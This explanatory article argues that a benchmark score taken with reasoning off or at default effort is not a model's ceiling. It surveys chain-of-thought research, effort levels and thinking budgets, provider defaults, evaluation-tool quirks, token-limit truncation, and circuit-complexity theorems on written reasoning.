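# Reasoning Settings and Benchmark Scores: Why a Result with Reasoning Off or at Default Effort Is Not a Model's Ceiling

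## Benchmark scores, written reasoning and the idea of a ceiling

A reasoning setting controls whether a large language model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and how much of that work it does. Changing this one setting can change a score substantially. In *Agents on Rails* (2026), Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 0 of 60 runs on a set of programming tickets at its default effort and in 16 of 60 at maximum effort. Someone who saw only the default result could easily have concluded that the model was useless for the job.

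### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results, and a score is one model's result under that rule. In *Agents on Rails*, an earlier round of the same Rails project, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave eight models 21 small programming jobs on an existing web application, worded like the bug reports and feature requests that programmers file. Each model tried each job three times. A run passed if the program then passed tests of its behavior that the model could not see, so a model with 58 passes in 63 runs scored 92%. Every run used the same harness (the software that hands out the tasks, executes the model's commands and collects the results) and the same limits on steps and cost.

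Benchmark designers also choose how to score runs. Ruby on Rails' *Rails is built for AI* explains that the project now grades each run from 0 to 1. A run that fails any required check scores 0, while a run that passes them all can earn more credit from optional checks. The project averages the runs within each task, then averages across tasks, so every task counts equally.

Question-and-answer benchmarks need a rule for finding the answer, since a model replies in prose. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) took the first number in the reply to an arithmetic problem as the answer, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375. Details like this can change a score greatly. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the paper's model scored 12.7% with one phrase introducing the answer and 54.3% with another. Guessing gets about half of such questions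 right, so the lower score probably reflects replies from which the rule could not extract a yes or a no.

Models read and write text as tokens, which Amazon describes as the smallest units of text a model can handle, such as a word, a phrase or a single character. Providers measure length and set prices in tokens, and the amount of reasoning a model has done is usually measured in tokens too. Reasoning tokens are those a model generates in a separate thinking phase before its answer. According to *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, they are billed as output even when the user never sees them.

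Most models pick their next token partly at random, so the same model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Hence two ways of counting. The figure called pass@1 is the average success of a single attempt. The figure called pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solves in at least one of k attempts, and it can never be lower than pass@1. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) supplied the standard way to estimate it. Make n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and count the c attempts that pass. Then

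pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success, so subtracting it from one leaves the share with at least one success. The benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with 50 passes in 200 attempts, where pass@1 is 0.25 and the formula puts pass@10 at about 0.95. The simpler calculation 1 − (1 − 0.25)^10 gives 0.94, a small error here, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* warns that estimates of this kind are consistently too low. The large rise from 25% to 95% comes from allowing ten attempts, with no change in the model or its reasoning. The pass@10 score also assumes that there is a way to recognise a successful attempt. Software tests can do that. For an exam question,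 the developer needs another way to choose, such as taking the most common answer, and the score then depends on how well that method works.

### How written reasoning became a setting

Written reasoning began as a way of wording the prompt, the text a user gives the model. By 2022 researchers commonly put a few solved examples before the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) included the working in those examples as well as the answers, and called the intermediate steps a chain of thought. In one of their problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After an example that showed only an answer, the model gave 27. After an example that showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. According to figures tabulated by Kojima and colleagues, PaLM, a Google model with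 540 billion parameters, scored 17.9% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems, with answer-only examples and 56.9% with eight examples that showed the working.

A few months later Kojima and colleagues showed that a model could do without the examples. They added one sentence after the question, "Let's think step by step", and let the model write. Then they sent the whole text back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get a reply they could mark. These are their scores for one OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, on GSM8K and on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems that take several steps:

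| What the model received | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| The question and "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight solved examples with the working | 93.0% | 48.7% |

The model's weights, the numbers set by training, were the same in all four rows. The team also picked the most likely token every time, in every row. This makes the two results without examples exactly repeatable, so random sampling cannot explain the rise from 17.7% to 78.7%.

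With these earlier methods, users had to know how to get a model to reason. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that succeed. It produced a long chain of thought before responding, and users saw only a summary. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose with the time it spent reasoning. Unless OpenAI said otherwise, it took o1's launch scores at the "maximal test-time compute setting". Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard exam for high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. The score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, and to 93% when it used a learned scoring function to choose among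 1,000.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, followed in January and described the training method. According to Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, the core of the method was a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, on maths and coding problems that software can check. The quality of the reasoning did not affect this reward. The model received a further reward for placing its reasoning between two markers, which made it easy for programs to separate the reasoning from the answer and hide it.

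R1 scored 79.8% on the same exam (pass@1), against 39.2% for the company's earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. V3 and R1 are different models, and the developers gave R1 a good deal of extra training, so the gap reflects both that training and the written reasoning. R1 had no built-in way to turn its reasoning off, so nobody could separate the two effects by comparing its scores with reasoning on and off.

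A month later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet let users choose whether the model answered at once or reasoned first. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) described it as the first hybrid reasoning model on the market. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) said that turning reasoning on gave "the very same model" more time. Developers could also set a thinking budget, which capped the reasoning tokens in one call, at up to 128,000 tokens. Any customer could now make the kind of before-and-after comparison that Kojima's team had made by rewording a prompt, just by changing a setting.

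Effort levels spread during roughly the same period. An effort level is a named setting, such as low, medium, high or max, that tells the model how much work to do without fixing a number of tokens. Raschka finds them in nearly all of today's leading models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has six.

### Off, default and highest

In a reasoning-off run, the tester disables the provider's thinking phase. The model can still reason by writing out its steps in the visible answer, as text-davinci-002 did in 2022, before thinking phases existed. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it labelled the model's main score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, "no extended thinking", but disclosed in an appendix that the model had a planning tool in which it could write down its thoughts as it worked. A reader who sees "off" therefore knows only that the thinking phase was disabled,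 and has to look elsewhere to find out whether the model could reason in other ways.

The default setting is whatever the provider applies when the caller specifies nothing. Providers choose different defaults, sometimes even for two of their own models. Anthropic leaves thinking off on Claude Opus 4.8 unless the caller asks for it, and on for Claude Opus 5. Kryukov and Petrov list the default as medium effort for GPT-5.6 Luna and max for the Chinese model Kimi K3. A "default" score can therefore be a reasoning-off score, a highest-setting score or something in between. Kryukov and Petrov ran every model at its default and printed the level beside each name, but readers still asked about it so often that Ruby on Rails (2026) repeated the answer in a follow-up post within days.

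The highest setting is the top effort level, or the largest thinking budget, that the provider offers for a model. It does not determine the number of attempts, the tools or the wording of the prompt, so a tester can run a model at max effort with a poor prompt and a tight limit on output.

### The mistaken inference

It is a mistake to infer from a model's benchmark score that it cannot score higher. People rarely state this inference outright, but they make it whenever they conclude, from a benchmark result whose reasoning setting they haven't checked, that a model can't solve a certain kind of problem.

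A benchmark score belongs to a model and a configuration together. The configuration is the full set of choices behind the score: model version, reasoning setting, token limits, sampling method, tools, harness and number of attempts. Raschka counted 72 combinations in the menus for GPT-5.6 alone, from two working modes, three models, six effort levels and two speeds. That is 24 combinations per model, not counting changes to the prompt or tools.

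A model's ceiling on a benchmark is the highest average score it would get under any configuration the rules permit. A test under one of those configurations gives a lower bound on the ceiling, allowing for chance variation over a limited number of attempts. To claim that the score is the ceiling, a tester would need some reason to believe that no other permitted configuration does better, and a single score isn't enough to show that.

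On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 scored 17.7% in the first row of the table, 78.7% with the extra sentence and 93.0% with eight worked examples. All three are correct measurements, but a tester who took either of the first two as the model's limit would have been wrong. The 93.0% is only the highest score in the table, and it may not be the model's limit either.

The highest reasoning setting is not necessarily the ceiling either. OpenAI's 74% for o1 came from the maximal setting, and a vote over 64 answers still added nine points. Written reasoning can also lower a score. In the main results of Kojima and colleagues, the sentence that greatly improved arithmetic scores lowered text-davinci-002's score on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, from 68.8% to 64.6%. A tester who ran only the version with more reasoning would have missed the higher score.

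A model's ceiling also depends on what it is permitted to do. OpenAI entered a model built on o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, under the contestants' limits of ten hours in total and 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, which was above the threshold for a gold medal. The first score is the relevant one for how the model does in the contest, because no contestant may submit 10,000 times. But it is far too low as a measure of what the model can produce when a machine can check every attempt.

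## How the settings work and what each provider does by default

A program that sends a question to a model can include reasoning settings in the request. Companies use similar names for these settings, but the same name often means different things, and leaving a setting blank has different effects on different models.

### The kinds of control

The simplest control is an on/off switch. Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, normally writes its reasoning between two markers and then answers. Raschka explains that when a developer turns thinking off, the software starts the reply with an empty pair of markers, and the model continues as if it had finished reasoning. It learned to do this because Alibaba trained it on some examples with reasoning between the markers and some with nothing between them.

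The switch affects only the thinking phase. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* advises developers who run that model with reasoning off to ask it to "think" or outline its steps before answering. The model then does some reasoning in the visible reply.

A thinking budget gives finer control. An example in Anthropic's *Extended thinking* allows 10,000 reasoning tokens in a reply limited to 16,000, which leaves at least 6,000 for the answer. When Qwen3 reaches its budget, the software stops the reasoning, inserts an instruction to stop thinking, and has the model answer from what it has written so far. According to Raschka, Alibaba did not train Qwen3 specifically to do this. NVIDIA did train Nemotron 3 Ultra to answer from unfinished reasoning, by cutting off the reasoning in training examples at random points and keeping the original final answers.

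Anthropic and Google have both deprecated reasoning budgets in favour of effort levels, according to *Reasoning*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) evaluation software, Inspect. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any request that contains a budget.

Effort levels are looser and cover more than thinking. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the setting applies to everything Claude writes, including tool calls, even when thinking is off. At lower levels, Claude makes fewer tool calls and explains less. On a programming benchmark, a lower effort level may therefore change how many files the model opens as well as how long it thinks.

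With adaptive thinking, the model decides on each request whether to think and for how long, and the effort level influences both. Anthropic says Claude always thinks at max effort, almost always thinks at high, sometimes skips thinking for simple questions at medium, and keeps it to a minimum at low. But Anthropic's *Steering thinking* warns that no level guarantees thinking on every request. During a series of tool calls, Claude can skip thinking on steps that only process a result, even at max.

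OpenAI also offers a pro mode, which its guide *Using GPT-5.6* describes as applying "more model work" to a request before returning a single answer. The guide does not specify whether that work consists of several attempts in parallel. In a separate multi-agent feature, one copy of GPT-5.6 hands parts of a task to other copies, which work in parallel, and then combines their results. Pro mode and effort are set independently, so "GPT-5.6 at medium" describes at least two configurations, one with pro mode and one without. The effort setting on grok-4.20-multi-agent, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looks like the others, but according to AISI its top level controls how many agents work together.

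### How a model learns an effort level

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models receive their reasoning effort level (low, medium or high) as a line of text in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's question. OpenAI has not published how GPT-5.6 handles its levels, but Raschka presumes it works similarly.

That line would do little for a model that had never seen it in training. Raschka describes two ways to teach it. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs each label with example answers of the desired length, and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the developer makes long answers more costly when the label calls for low effort. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, learned in the second way. Its effort setting is a number between 0 and 1, and its developers changed the cost of each token to match. They have not disclosed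 the formula, but in its simplest form such a reward would be

reward = correctness − λ(e) × number of tokens

where e is the requested effort and λ(e) is the cost of one token at that effort.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and another 5,000 tokens of checking would raise the chance of being correct from 70% to 90%. The checking adds 0.2 to the expected reward. At low effort, a penalty of 0.0001 per token subtracts 0.5, so training pushes the model to stop early. At high effort, a penalty of 0.00001 per token subtracts 0.05, so training pushes the model to check. Such a model would learn to skip checks at low effort even when they were likely to help, and its low-effort score would reflect that.

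Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, used a harsher rule on simple tasks that software can mark. According to Raschka, who cites its technical report, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, but any answer that went over its token budget, even a correct one, earned −1. Moonshot first trained a version with a generous budget for max effort, then lowered the budget to train versions for high and low. It did this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, which produced nine specialist models, and then trained a single model to imitate all nine.

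DeepSeek V4 also began as separate specialists. One answers directly, one reasons at ordinary length, and one, Think Max, reasons with a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and a smaller penalty for length. Think Max also receives an instruction that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." Raschka points out that pasting this sentence into another model's prompt would not have the same effect, because the behaviour comes from training.

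With an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, Moonshot found that using a fixed token budget in training to keep answers short could leave a model unable to make good use of extra tokens later. It addressed this by alternating between training periods with and without the budget. In a test on a related model, this method cut token use by 25% to 30% with little change in benchmark results.

Effort labels therefore follow no common standard across companies. Each developer decides how much reasoning "high" should produce, usually without publishing the penalty or budget behind it. The highest level is also only the most reasoning that the developer chose to train the model for and offer.

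### One request for "none"

Inspect accepts seven effort values, from "none" to "max", and translates each into whatever the model's provider understands. AISI publishes the translations. Here is what happens to a request for "none":

| Model or host | Result of asking for "none" through Inspect |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Thinking is off |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No thinking at the start, but short notes between tool calls |
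| Claude Opus 5.5 | The model reasons anyway, at medium unless the tester has set another level |
| Gemini 3 Pro | The model reasons anyway, and Inspect logs a warning |
| GPT-6 Astra | The provider returns an error |
| Models hosted by Groq or Together | Inspect leaves the setting out, and the default applies |

A tester who ran the same script on Claude Opus 5 and then on Opus 5.5 would get a reasoning-off score for the first and a medium-effort score for the second, both labeled "none". If reasoning helps on that benchmark, the improvement would look larger than it was. Anthropic documents that Opus 5.5 rejects requests to disable thinking, so a tester who called Anthropic's service directly would notice the problem at once. Inspect leaves the instruction out instead, so the run completes.

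Some OpenAI models let users turn reasoning off, while others in the same family don't. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to use "low" for those two. OpenAI lists GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as rejecting "none" too. Outside testers can't produce a reasoning-off score for these four models, so even a score at the lowest available setting includes some reasoning.

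Turning reasoning off can also change how the model's words are sampled. From GPT-5.5 onward, OpenAI's service doesn't accept a temperature, the number that controls how random the word choices are, while the model is reasoning. AISI explains that Inspect drops the temperature in that case, with a warning, but sends it when the tester sets reasoning effort to "none". A tester who sets the temperature to zero and compares "none" with "medium" is therefore comparing two sampling methods as well as two reasoning settings.

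### What "high" can mean

Claude 3.7 and several later Claude models have thinking budgets but no effort levels. When a tester requests an effort level for one of these models, Inspect converts it to a budget of 4,096 tokens for "low", 10,000 for "medium", 16,000 for "high", and 32,000 for either of the top two levels. AISI chose these figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted budgets of up to 128,000 tokens, so a run labelled "max" in Inspect gave it a quarter of its maximum budget.

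OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, does the same conversion differently. It multiplies the limit on the whole reply by a fraction: 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. High effort with a limit of 16,000 tokens gives a reasoning budget of 12,800, while medium effort with a limit of 64,000 gives 32,000. A medium run can therefore have two and a half times the reasoning budget of a high run on the same model, because of a limit that the tester may have thought only controlled costs.

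Other models have fewer levels than Inspect, so several Inspect values select the same setting. Gemini 3 models treat "high", "xhigh" and "max" alike. Mistral Medium 3.5 has only "none" and "high", and Inspect sends "high" for all six of its values above "none". A researcher who tested that model at every level from "minimal" to "max" would measure one setting six times, and the flat line on the chart could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model gains nothing from more effort.

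Even when the label reaches the model intact, it may not reflect how much reasoning took place. AISI warns that GPT-5.6 models treat effort as an upper limit and may use no reasoning tokens on a prompt they classify as easy, even at higher levels. If the model misclassifies a hard question as easy, the tester can get a "high effort" answer with no separate reasoning behind it. The reasoning token count that OpenAI returns with each response is better evidence than the label of how much reasoning took place.

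### The defaults, and where the documentation disagrees

Many testers set nothing. These are the effort levels that then apply to a range of recent models:

| Default effort | Models | Documented by |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mistral Medium 3.5 | AISI |
| Minimal | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | AISI |
| Low | Grok 4.3 | AISI |
| Medium | GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI, AISI |
| Medium | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, AISI |
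| High | Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic, AISI |
| High | DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI |
| Max | Kimi K3 | Raschka, AISI |

A leaderboard that ran every model at its default reasoning setting would compare a Mistral model with reasoning off to a Kimi model at its highest level.

The documentation conflicts for several slightly older models. AISI lists the default for GPT-5.1 as medium, but OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-5.1*, lists it as none, as do OpenAI's launch announcement and Microsoft's reference page for programmers, *ReasoningEffort type*. AISI also lists medium for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.2*, *Using GPT-5.4* and *GPT-5.4 mini* list none. For GPT-5.4 Pro, AISI lists high and OpenAI lists medium.

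OpenAI sets these defaults and its own pages are consistent, so AISI's entries are probably wrong. Someone who evaluated GPT-5.2 in Inspect without setting the effort, then looked up the default in AISI's list to report it, would describe a reasoning-off run as a medium-effort one, and readers would think the model had used reasoning.

Sources also disagree, on a smaller point, about Claude's default effort. AISI lists it as "adaptive" for Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, while Anthropic gives it as high and cautions that adaptive is a thinking mode, not an effort level. AISI probably confused the two settings. *Adaptive thinking*, Amazon's guide to using Claude on AWS, marks high as the default in a table that also covers Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sets to medium. Amazon may not have updated the label.

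The effort and thinking settings are easy to confuse, and the confusion is serious with Claude Opus 4.8. Its effort defaults to high, but its thinking is off unless the caller asks for it, so a request that sets neither runs at high effort with no thinking phase. The label "Opus 4.8, high effort" would be accurate for that run, but most readers would wrongly assume that thinking was on.

### Changes that a tester may not notice

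Moving to a newer model can change the reasoning setting even when a tester's script stays the same. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 reasoned at medium effort by default. GPT-5.1 arrived in the API (the interface that programs use) on 13 November 2025 with "none" as its default (Willison, 2025, *Introducing GPT-5.1 for developers*). GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 kept that default, and GPT-5.5 returned to medium. A chart of OpenAI's progress based on default scores would therefore show three models without reasoning between earlier and later models with it, and part of any dip in the middle would come from the setting.

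Anthropic also changed the defaults of its Opus models. It turned thinking on by default with Opus 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* dates to 24 July 2026, and lowered the default effort from high to medium with Opus 5.5. Anthropic tells developers that a request that omits the effort level runs one level lower on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5.

Setting the level explicitly solves only part of the problem, because developers also change what the levels mean. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, so the same label produces a different amount of thinking. It describes Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high. For Sonnet 5.5 and several other recent models, the company advises developers to test a range of levels rather than carry over an old setting. The amount of reasoning may therefore differ considerably across three generations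 of models even if a researcher sets them all to "high".

The available settings also depend on the product. Users of the Claude app cannot turn thinking off for Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, but developers using the API can, at high effort or below. Someone who tries a benchmark question in the app may therefore get a better answer than the published reasoning-off score would suggest, without either result being wrong.

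Software between the tester and the model can also change the effort level. If a model rejects a level sent through LiteLLM, a program that gives many models a common interface, Inspect retries with the next level down that the model accepts. It warns the tester once, which is easy to miss in a log of several thousand requests.

The substitution can also happen on the provider's servers, where client software cannot detect it from the request. AISI reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro currently runs low-effort requests at high effort, and DeepSeek has indicated that it will change this. Until it does, a test comparing low and high effort on that model runs both at high effort, so similar scores would not show that brief reasoning works just as well. Repeating the test after the change might well show a drop at low effort, even though the model's weights had stayed the same.

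Reasoning can also turn off unintentionally when an agent uses tools. Anthropic treats a whole series of tool calls, up to the final reply, as one turn, and thinking can't be switched on or off within a turn. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a harness changes the setting between a tool call and its result, the service silently disables thinking for that request instead of returning an error. Anthropic suggests checking the response for thinking blocks, which hold the reasoning. A harness with this fault could run a model with reasoning on for the first step of each task and off for some of the later steps.

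Models also differ in how much of their own earlier reasoning they receive as input. By default, GPT-5.6 receives the reasoning it produced earlier in a conversation, if the harness sends it back or has OpenAI store it. OpenAI's earlier models received only the reasoning from the current turn. On a benchmark with several rounds of conversation, the newer model can therefore use more of its earlier reasoning at the same effort level.

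### Answers cut off by a token limit

Nearly every request limits the length of the reply, and reasoning counts toward that limit. OpenAI warns that a model can reach the limit before it writes any visible text, in which case the customer pays for the reasoning but gets no answer. OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first, since a hard problem can take tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Its sample code sets the limit at 300 tokens and prints a message if the model runs out during reasoning.

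If a limit on the whole reply cuts a model off while it is still reasoning, the reply is empty, and a benchmark harness that doesn't check for this marks it wrong. A model that was one line from the correct result could then score the same as one that had made no progress. With a thinking budget, the software ends only the reasoning, so the model can still answer.

A token limit that is generous with reasoning off can be far too low with reasoning on. A sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models* allows 32,768 tokens on a test with reasoning on, and 1,024 on a simpler test with reasoning off. Turning reasoning on for the simpler test without raising the limit would probably cut off many of the answers. Raising the effort level can cause the same problem. Anthropic's sample code for medium effort on Opus 5.5 sets a limit of 4,096 tokens, while for Opus 5 at its two highest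 effort levels the company suggests starting at 64,000. If a tester raises the effort but keeps the old limit, the score may fall, which would look like evidence that more reasoning makes the model worse.

In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a programmer reported asking GPT-5.4 to explain the theory of relativity with reasoning set to "none". Without a token limit, the model answered normally and the service recorded no reasoning tokens. With a limit of 100 tokens, the service returned an empty reply and recorded 100 reasoning tokens. A second user confirmed the behaviour and found that OpenAI's newer interface did not have it. A third thought that the older interface withholds any unfinished answer and counts all of it as reasoning, and that the model does a little unbilled reasoning even at "none". A later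 reply said the engineering team was looking into it. Whether the model used up the limit on reasoning or the interface withheld an unfinished answer, a benchmark harness would have recorded a failure on a question the model could answer.

Testers can detect truncation by counting unfinished replies. NVIDIA's software does this automatically. In NVIDIA's example, 2,860 of 3,672 responses contained reasoning and all 2,860 finished it, so the limit was high enough. When some replies are unfinished, testers can use the count to work out how far off the score could be. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, runs out of tokens on 40 and solves 54 of the other 60, for a score of 54%. With enough tokens, it might have solved none of the 40 or all of them, so its score without the limit could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, ignoring chance variation.

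## Theory: what written reasoning adds and what one score can prove

A model that writes out its steps does more computation before it answers. Since 2023, computer scientists have proved that some problems require this extra computation. Their theorems explain how one model can earn two very different scores, but they don't predict how high a given model will score. Judging what a published score proves requires a separate, simpler argument about bounds.

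### Why written tokens add steps

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, which chooses each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions at the same time, but depends on the results of the layer before it. A longer question therefore adds parallel work but no layers. If the model has to answer straight away, the number of layers limits how many steps it can carry out that each depend on the last.

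Each token the model writes joins the input, and the model runs all its layers again. After 500 tokens it has made 500 passes, and each pass could use what the earlier ones wrote. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in the transformer's "effective depth" in proportion to the number of tokens it generates. A model that writes can also continue until it has finished. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) adds that a single pass cannot decide partway through that a question needs more steps.

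The tokens have to carry results forward, though. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that filler such as a row of dots gives a model more positions to work on in parallel but does not lengthen the sequence of steps, because the filler is the same whatever the model has computed. This fits an early test by Wei and colleagues, in which a model that wrote only dots before its answer did no better than when it answered directly.

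### Five objects and a list of swaps

Put five objects in a row and give the model a list of swaps. It has to name the final order.

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| Swap positions 4 and 5 | C E B A D |

For each line, a model that writes down the right-hand column only has to read the last order, apply one swap and write the result. A list ten times as long takes ten times as many lines, but no line is harder.

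A model that answers immediately must combine all the swaps inside its layers. It can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces 1,024 swaps to one overall rearrangement in ten rounds. Each doubling of the list adds a round, but the number of layers is fixed. If this is the best available method, then for any given transformer some lists are too long.

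Most computer scientists believe that no method can work through a list of swaps of any length in a fixed number of rounds, but nobody has proved it. Such methods do exist for some similar problems. If the instructions were "add 3" and "add 5", the model could count how many there were of each kind and work out the total, because their order would not matter as it does with swaps.

### The theorems and their assumptions

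Researchers study this question by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each output yes or no. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path through it. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the main groups of problems, called complexity classes. In all the circuit classes here, the number of gates can grow at most polynomially with the input length n (as n² or n³, for instance, but not 2ⁿ).

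- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may take any number of inputs.
- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. With these a circuit can count.
- NC¹ allows only two inputs per gate, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of n, like the rounds of pairing in the swap example.
- P contains everything that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

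The swap problem is among the hardest in NC¹, because a fixed-depth method for it would yield one for every problem in the class. Believing that no such method exists therefore amounts to believing that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. This holds only for five or more objects. With four or fewer, the rearrangements have a simpler structure that fixed-depth circuits can use.

Feng and colleagues studied two school exercises, evaluating an arithmetic expression and solving a set of linear equations. They did the arithmetic modulo a prime number, so that a short list of tokens covers every value. They assumed that the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, and that the transformer stores its internal numbers with about log n bits each, where n is the problem size. They proved that a transformer with any fixed number of layers, and a width that grows as any polynomial in n, must fail on at least one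 expression at some length if it answers at once. The same is true of equations. If it writes out its working, a transformer of constant width can handle every length, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how the number of written steps matters. They proved that a transformer with t steps can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In the other direction, a Turing machine can reproduce the transformer's work in about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their results give this picture:

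| Steps written on an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need no more than a logarithmic amount of memory |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the swaps, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

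The limits in the table apply to transformers with log n bits of precision, but the abilities depend on further assumptions. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier positions, and Merrill and Sabharwal assumed an idealised version that gives equal weight to every position it selects. They also slightly changed which positions it can select and how the model rescales its internal numbers.

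The second row shows that a few written tokens hardly help, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would make a difference. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 form only 1,024 possible sequences, so a circuit can try them all at once and keep the consistent one instead of producing the tokens in order. A thousand such tokens form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, which is far too many to try.

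A fixed thinking budget therefore runs out on long enough problems. If writing one order of the five objects takes ten tokens, a budget of 4,096 tokens covers about 400 swaps, and a model given 1,000 swaps cannot write out every order.

Li and colleagues proved the result for the swap problem itself, posed as the yes-or-no question of whether a sequence of n rearrangements returns five objects to their original order. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and about log n bits of precision can answer for every length without written steps. A transformer that writes about n steps can. In their construction, each written token records the output of one gate in a circuit, so T tokens are enough to imitate a circuit of T gates. The construction allows different weights for each input length, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all lengths.

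They also proved a version that does not depend on an unproved assumption. If the number of bits stays fixed as the input grows, which is closer to real hardware, a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in AC⁰. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that AC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ and excludes the five-object problem.

### How the theory compares with trained models

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, which is what guessing a number from 1 to 5 would give. Models that wrote the intermediate orders did well. These models had also received more information in training, so the team trained another group to predict the intermediate orders without being able to use them as input. That group failed too, which suggests that the advantage came from using the intermediate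 orders as input.

The theorems so far concern worst cases, so a transformer could fail on a few awkward lists and still score 99% on a test. He and colleagues studied average scores, using the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. On long enough random lists, no fixed-depth circuit does noticeably better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. For circuits with majority gates, this result must also assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, because proving it without that assumption would prove that they are. He and colleagues call the best fixed-depth score the task's "ceiling". It limits what any transformer can score by answering at once, whereas a model's ceiling on a benchmark also covers runs with reasoning.

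Their small transformers scored 100% on lists of up to 128 moves when they wrote every intermediate result. When the team replaced that text with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. Models trained to answer without steps could follow only about the first 8 moves of a list with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Adding layers extends this range, as the theory suggests, but a longer list still exceeds it.

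A model can also gain extra steps without writing. Looped transformers run the same layers repeatedly on their internal numbers before producing a token. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), they can match the deterministic computations of written reasoning in the same number of steps. Such a model could therefore do long sequential work while producing zero reasoning tokens.

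### What the theorems leave open

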